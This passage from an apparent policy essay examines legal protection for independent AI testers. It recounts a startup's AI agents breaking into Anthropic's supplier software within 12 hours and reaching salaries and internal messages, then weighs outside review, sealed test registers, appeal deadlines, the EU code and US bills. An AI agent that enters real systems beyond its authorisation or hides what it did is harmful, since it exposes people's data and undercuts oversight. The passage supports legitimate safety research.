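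Most public accounts trace back to the Washington Post, which saw Cathedral's report. Cathedral's founders came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff spent a few days trying to break into Anthropic and failed, then set AI agents to work. In under 12 hours the agents found a way in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details for some customers and partners. Source code and models were not exposed.

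Cathedral reported the flaws to Anthropic in early October 2026 and also told the software's makers, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

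Both may be telling the truth, since a tester can read very little data and still leave things out of the report. Outsiders can't settle the question without a full record of what the agents did, and each side had a reason to present the case in its own favor. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, so a dramatic finding was good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious, and thought they showed a weakness in how Anthropic dealt with its software suppliers. His assessment is evidence that the test was useful, but it doesn't show whether Cathedral followed the rules.

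Prior notice might have reduced the dispute. If Cathedral had written to Anthropic before turning to the outside software, Anthropic could have said whether the programme covered it and brought in the suppliers. But notice would also have alerted Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's defences, but it would be much less so if the staff had been warned.

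A written agreement beforehand on which systems to enter, when to stop and what to record would probably have reduced the argument over the rules. But if Anthropic had refused permission, the flaws, which were in software that Inc. Russia says many other companies use, might have stayed open until somebody less friendly found them. Anthropic took the affected services offline and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed a fix, so the test led to repairs that Anthropic evidently thought necessary.

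Cathedral already had something like protection after the fact. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the work authorised testing, but the protection became doubtful as soon as Anthropic said that Cathedral had broken its rules. Anthropic owned the systems, wrote the rules, alleged the breach and had kept the final decision on good faith. A clearer promise from Anthropic would not have fixed that, or bound the software suppliers or the employees whose salary details the agents could reach.

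TechRadar could not tell whether Anthropic would pay Cathedral a bounty. UA.News reports that Anthropic also informed federal officials about the incident. Cathedral could probably cope with that, since it already works for the government and has raised $160 million from investors. If a student had found the same flaws and Anthropic had accused them of the same omission, the student would have had to persuade Anthropic to change its mind or pay for a lawyer.

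## Arrangements that combine advance review with protection

A student in Cathedral's position would have little money, and nobody else would have a record of the student's plans. A university or another outside body could provide that record by reviewing or logging the test in advance, without giving the developer a veto. Other arrangements let the developer decide whether to allow the test, but limit how long the developer may take and what it may do to the researcher afterwards.

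### Review by a university or another outside body

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers either let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers' accounts to protect, or keep that decision and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. A university or nonprofit has no product to defend, so it has less reason than the developer to turn down a study that might produce bad publicity.

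In the self-harm study, the researcher would send the plan for 300 conversations to a panel at their university. A good panel would notice that the developer's staff might believe a real child was in danger, and could offer to take urgent calls from developers about its researchers' accounts. The review would settle beforehand whether the researcher designed the test to avoid harm, a question that HackerOne's wording leaves until afterwards.

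The panel might still be slow. If it met once a month, it would take about as long as Anthropic's four-weekly reviews did in 2024. A university's lawyers might also be more nervous than the developer, since a mistaken approval could draw the university into a lawsuit. Someone like Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended, may have no university to ask.

A nonprofit reviewer could accept people like Southen. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme for auditors, with several certificate levels and extra training for academics, including graduate students. People without a certificate could still do limited work on an audit, such as technical analysis. A similar scheme could vet independent testers. But if developers protected only certificate holders, careful amateurs would be no better off than they are now.

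Outside review may still distort the results, depending on what the reviewer tells the developer. To keep its filters from closing a researcher's account, the developer has to know which account is the researcher's. The reviewer could keep the list of researchers and confirm a name only when the developer is about to suspend someone.

Another option is a researcher API, a separate connection through which approved researchers' programs can send requests to the model. The outside body would issue the access codes, so the developer would know that a request came from an approved researcher but not which one. The developer could also keep old versions of the model available there and loosen the filters for researchers who need to test the model behind them.

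A researcher API would suit someone checking whether a particular jailbreak works on the underlying model. It would not suit the self-harm study well, because it might lack the memory and filters that a teenager meets in the ordinary chatbot. It would also label every request as research, so the developer could answer those requests more carefully. The developer could close the API or raise its price, as X did with its free service for academics.

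The invented study from earlier, worth 10,000 and costing 3,000, roughly shows how much these drawbacks matter. Suppose an outside body takes two weeks to answer and approves nine applications in ten. The study loses 10% of its value each month, so it is worth 9,487 when the answer arrives. Applying still costs 500, and approval still removes the legal risk.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected net value |
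|---|---|---|
| Slow and uncertain approval by the developer | as before | 1,645 |
| Outside review | 0.9 × (9,487 − 3,000) − 500 | 5,338 |
| Outside review, with protection after the fact for anyone refused | 0.9 × 6,487 + 0.1 × (6,487 − 800) − 500 | 5,907 |
| Protection after the fact alone | as before | 6,200 |

Most of the improvement over the developer's slow approval comes from speed and a high approval rate, both of which a developer could provide itself. Letting refused applicants go ahead under an ordinary safe harbor closes about two-thirds of the remaining gap. The outside body has a clearer advantage in studies that lose half their value if the developer knows which accounts are used. Such a study is worth 1,500 with instant approval by the developer and 5,338 with outside review that keeps the accounts secret.

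Advance review would give developers some of what they want. The reviewer would check applicants' identities and plans, making it harder to use research as a pretext for misuse. For tests involving weapons information, a qualified reviewer could reject a proposal before the model produced anything, much as British ministers will decide who may test whether models can generate child abuse images. But few university panels could judge a biology jailbreak, so a developer might reasonably insist on a specialist reviewer for those subjects.

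### A register that stays closed during the test

A researcher could instead file a test plan with a neutral body that shows it to the developer only after the test is over. No such register for AI testers appears to exist. The closest proposal is in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends pre-registration, in which auditors fix their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see any results. This is meant to stop auditors from fitting their conclusions to early findings, but a dated plan could also help a researcher accused of bad faith.

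For the self-harm study, the researcher would file a plan with the register giving the account name, the dates, the number of conversations, the rule for counting an answer as bad, and the conditions for stopping the test early. The register would date the plan and lock it. After the last conversation, the researcher would report to the developer, and the register would release the plan. If the developer alleged bad faith, a judge could compare the researcher's conduct with the plan.

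Cryptography could hide a plan's contents even from the register. A standard program can turn a document into a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. The register would store the code, and the researcher would later produce the plan to show that it matched. But a person could deposit 20 different plans and reveal whichever made their conduct look best, so the register would have to publish how many plans each person had deposited.

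Sealed registration would avoid nearly all the delay. The developer could not choose the researchers or their subjects, or treat the accounts differently. In the invented example, if registering cost the researcher 100, it would pay for itself by reducing the chance of a dispute from 0.2% to 0.175%.

This arrangement works least well against account bans. If a filter closes the account at conversation 40, the register can help only if the developer learns that the account belongs to a study, which ends the secrecy. The first 40 conversations would still show how the chatbot treats an ordinary user, and the researcher could report the rest separately. The developer would have to decide to suspend an account before it could consult the register, because otherwise it could look up every account and soon have the whole list. The developer could not look up accounts in a register that held only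 fingerprints, so researchers who wanted this protection would have to deposit their account names in readable form.

Exploratory jailbreaking is also hard to register in advance, because the tester changes approach after each refusal. A registered plan could set limits on subjects, accounts and dates without listing the prompts.

A sealed register would be less useful to a developer than prior notification, because the developer's staff would learn nothing until a ban or the end of the test. Nobody could stop a dangerous test either. The register therefore suits studies of bias, bad advice or invented facts much better than attempts to extract instructions for a weapon.

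### Appeals with deadlines and reasons

Even the developer's own approval would be tolerable if decisions were quick. In the invented example, approval that was sure to be granted was as good as protection after the fact if it arrived within about nine days. The two business days that Amazon's cloud business promised in 2016 would meet that standard, but the 14 business days it now asks for before a network stress test would not.

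A deadline has little effect unless missing it has a consequence. If silence counted as consent, a developer without enough staff to read applications could not block studies by ignoring them. Researchers would in effect be notifying the developer, which would have a right to object. The developer would also have to give reasons for refusing, since it might otherwise refuse everything the day before the deadline.

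If a developer explains why it refused a study, the researcher can change the plan, and publishing refusals would let outsiders count how often the developer turned down studies of a topic such as copyright. Detailed reasons are riskier in disputes over banned accounts, because explaining exactly which words triggered a filter would help the next attacker avoid them. The developer could name the rule it thought the user had broken without revealing those words.

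Longpre and colleagues sketched a 30-day period for appeals, which is too long for a study of a chatbot that may change within the month. Reopening every account during an appeal would help researchers but also give wrongdoers more time. A developer could reopen an account within two days if a university or register confirmed that it belonged to a study, and keep the others closed until it had decided their appeals. Researchers could then start without telling the developer and would reveal the study only if a filter intervened.

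Somebody also has to settle disputes over good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audited companies have fixed opportunities to correct errors and add evidence, and that auditors record the companies' objections. Remaining disputes would go to arbitration or a similar process without delaying the audit. Independent arbitration would address the complaint about developers that reserve "sole discretion" for themselves. But a student could hardly afford half an arbitrator's fee, and if the developer paid it all, arbitrators might want to please the developer in order to be hired again.

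### The European code of practice

The European Union already has a version of advance selection combined with protection. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

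Appendix 3.5, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers the full risk assessment that a developer carries out before putting a model on the market and again after certain changes. In addition to its own testing, the developer must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model. They need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, proper information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their express permission.

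There are two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, the developer must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access includes the models' written reasoning, where available. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants.

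The measure does bar retaliation, both "legal" and "technical", against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. It therefore covers account bans as well as lawsuits. The protection lasts as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
- They do not intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do come across such data, they collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows.
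- They do not deliberately use their access in ways that put the public at serious risk.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone. Disclosure under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat.
- They follow the developer's published disclosure procedure, which may not delay publication by more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary".

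These conditions should suit researchers. The first three forbid only intentional conduct, so an evaluator whose AI agent reached real systems by accident, as AISI's did, would probably keep the protection. Under HackerOne's statement, that evaluator would have to argue about whether the test was "designed to avoid any harm". Thirty business days is about six weeks, less than half the usual 90 days, though a developer could ask for more time if publication would materially increase the risk.

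The measure's main limit is that it protects only evaluators whom the developer has selected. A graduate student who tests ChatGPT at home without applying would probably not be protected. OpenAI could therefore honour the measure and still forbid "unsolicited safety testing". The measure also sets no deadline for answering applications, so a developer could leave applicants waiting, and it does not require reasons for refusals. Published criteria would at least make favouritism easier to spot.

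An evaluator with the less protected version can learn things that an ordinary account would not reveal. But the developer supplies the access and knows who is using it, so the arrangement is poorly suited to tests that depend on secrecy. The measure also includes no remedy for an evaluator who suffers retaliation. Complaining to the EU's AI Office is presumably the most practical course, since developers use the code to show the authorities that they comply.

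Most of the leading developers have signed the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Midjourney are not on the list.

### Proposals in the United States

American proposals go further than the EU code in protecting testers whom the developer has not chosen, but none of those described here has become law. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, asks policymakers and developers to protect good-faith testing "under disclosed rules of engagement". Testers would be protected from lawsuits and account suspensions if they disclosed flaws responsibly, did not take or misuse sensitive information, and broke no other laws.

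The paper rejects blanket immunity. Testers would have to show that they had met the conditions for protection, so a dated plan and a complete log would be valuable. If somebody disputed their claim, a court or other decision-maker could settle it after the test. The main risk the paper describes is that professional auditors, who have far less money than the companies they examine, might refuse to assess the riskiest systems for fear that a company would sue over a report that damaged its share price.

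*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published in June 2025, also supports a safe harbor for outside evaluators. It treats responsible disclosure separately. Researchers and developers still have to agree on which systems outsiders should test and how much notice a developer should get before a researcher publicises a flaw. The report doesn't propose notice before testing, and it doesn't endorse any particular bill.

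State legislators have since regulated the developers of advanced models without adopting that recommendation. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, the August 2026 review by disclose.io, covers ten bills in seven states. Four have become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the bills contains a safe harbor for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an AI model, and none makes researchers liable for anything.

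That finding concerns people who use a model to test other software. It applies less to people who test the model itself, but the bills seem to offer them nothing either.

The review argues that the bills could still make research harder. They typically require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, which several bills define as causing more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary security tests cause nowhere near that much harm. But a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of such attacks has one more reason to block an ambiguous request, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission to test the target. The review presents this as an inference and notes that developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

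Connecticut's law partly avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization" or beyond the authorisation granted, so a test that the system's owner has approved does not count as one. This helps a hired security tester but not someone who jailbreaks a chatbot without asking, because that person has no authorisation.

Proposals for expert testing panels have tended to protect the companies that use them. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, wanted states to certify panels that would test AI products for companies that volunteered, in return for some form of legal protection for those companies. A California bill like this, SB 813, stalled in 2025, and Fathom planned to return with a revised version in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against giving companies broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits by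 unqualified auditors.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a safe harbor for AI safety researchers in June 2024. Two years later, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act circulated for discussion in Congress. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the act would license independent organisations to audit the largest developers and give those auditors immunity from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. It would also protect developers' employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. The summary lists no protection for an unaffiliated person who tests a chatbot.

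The statutory immunity for auditors would bind injured outsiders, which a developer's promise cannot do. Unless the developer remains liable, the immunity also comes close to the liability gap that *Frontier AI Auditing* warns about.

For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, though not laws on their use. A state safe harbor for people testing released chatbots might have survived, depending on how a court classified it.

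Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years, to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The developer could pay for the audit, but neither it nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Licensed organisations would assess the very largest developers. These provisions concern auditors that the developer retains, so they would not help an independent red-teamer. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to House committees on 23 July. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

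### Protection depends on a way to report

Nearly every safe harbor, including HackerOne's, requires researchers to report what they find. A researcher who can't find the right channel, or whose flaw doesn't fit the form, may lose the protection despite having tested carefully. Developers also learn little from outsiders whose reports don't reach them.

In 2026 Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The number of required answers ranged from four on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to about 20 on a form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, although possessing or submitting the evidence can be a crime. They also found little sign that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might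 have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI is a free reporting tool whose developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, before building it. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the ordinary report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case. Six answers are compulsory, and a full report has up to 30 fields.

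The tool accepts any kind of flaw, so the self-harm study's 12 bad answers in 300 would qualify even though they aren't a security hole. The researcher can download the report without sending it to anyone, or send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The report uses a standard format that the recipients' computers can read, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots doesn't have to fill in a different form for each.

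A report sent to a neutral recipient could also serve as evidence of good faith. FLARE-AI does not store reports, but a copy sent to CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, would give someone other than the developer a dated record. Portugal's law creates a similar record by requiring researchers to notify the national cybersecurity centre. The record would show when the researcher reported the flaw, but not whether the test was careful.

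However, researchers could lose their protection by sending the report widely. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit whom researchers may tell about a flaw, so a researcher who sent the same report to both companies and a public incident database might break both companies' rules. For researchers to use this feature safely, the safe harbors would need an exception for reports to other affected developers and recognised coordinators.

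The California report gives reasons for such an exception. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a flaw in an image generator may point to a problem in its training data or in the apps built on it. The report therefore calls for ways to send findings to everyone who may need to act on them.

FLARE-AI's effect on reporting is still uncertain. Security researchers tried early versions using flaws they had already found. These trials helped the team fix confusing terms and missing options, but they don't show whether more people will report flaws or whether developers will respond faster. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason the tool keeps no central copy. They add that reporting systems do not settle researchers' liability. A researcher who sent a report to five developers would still need a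 promise not to sue from each one.
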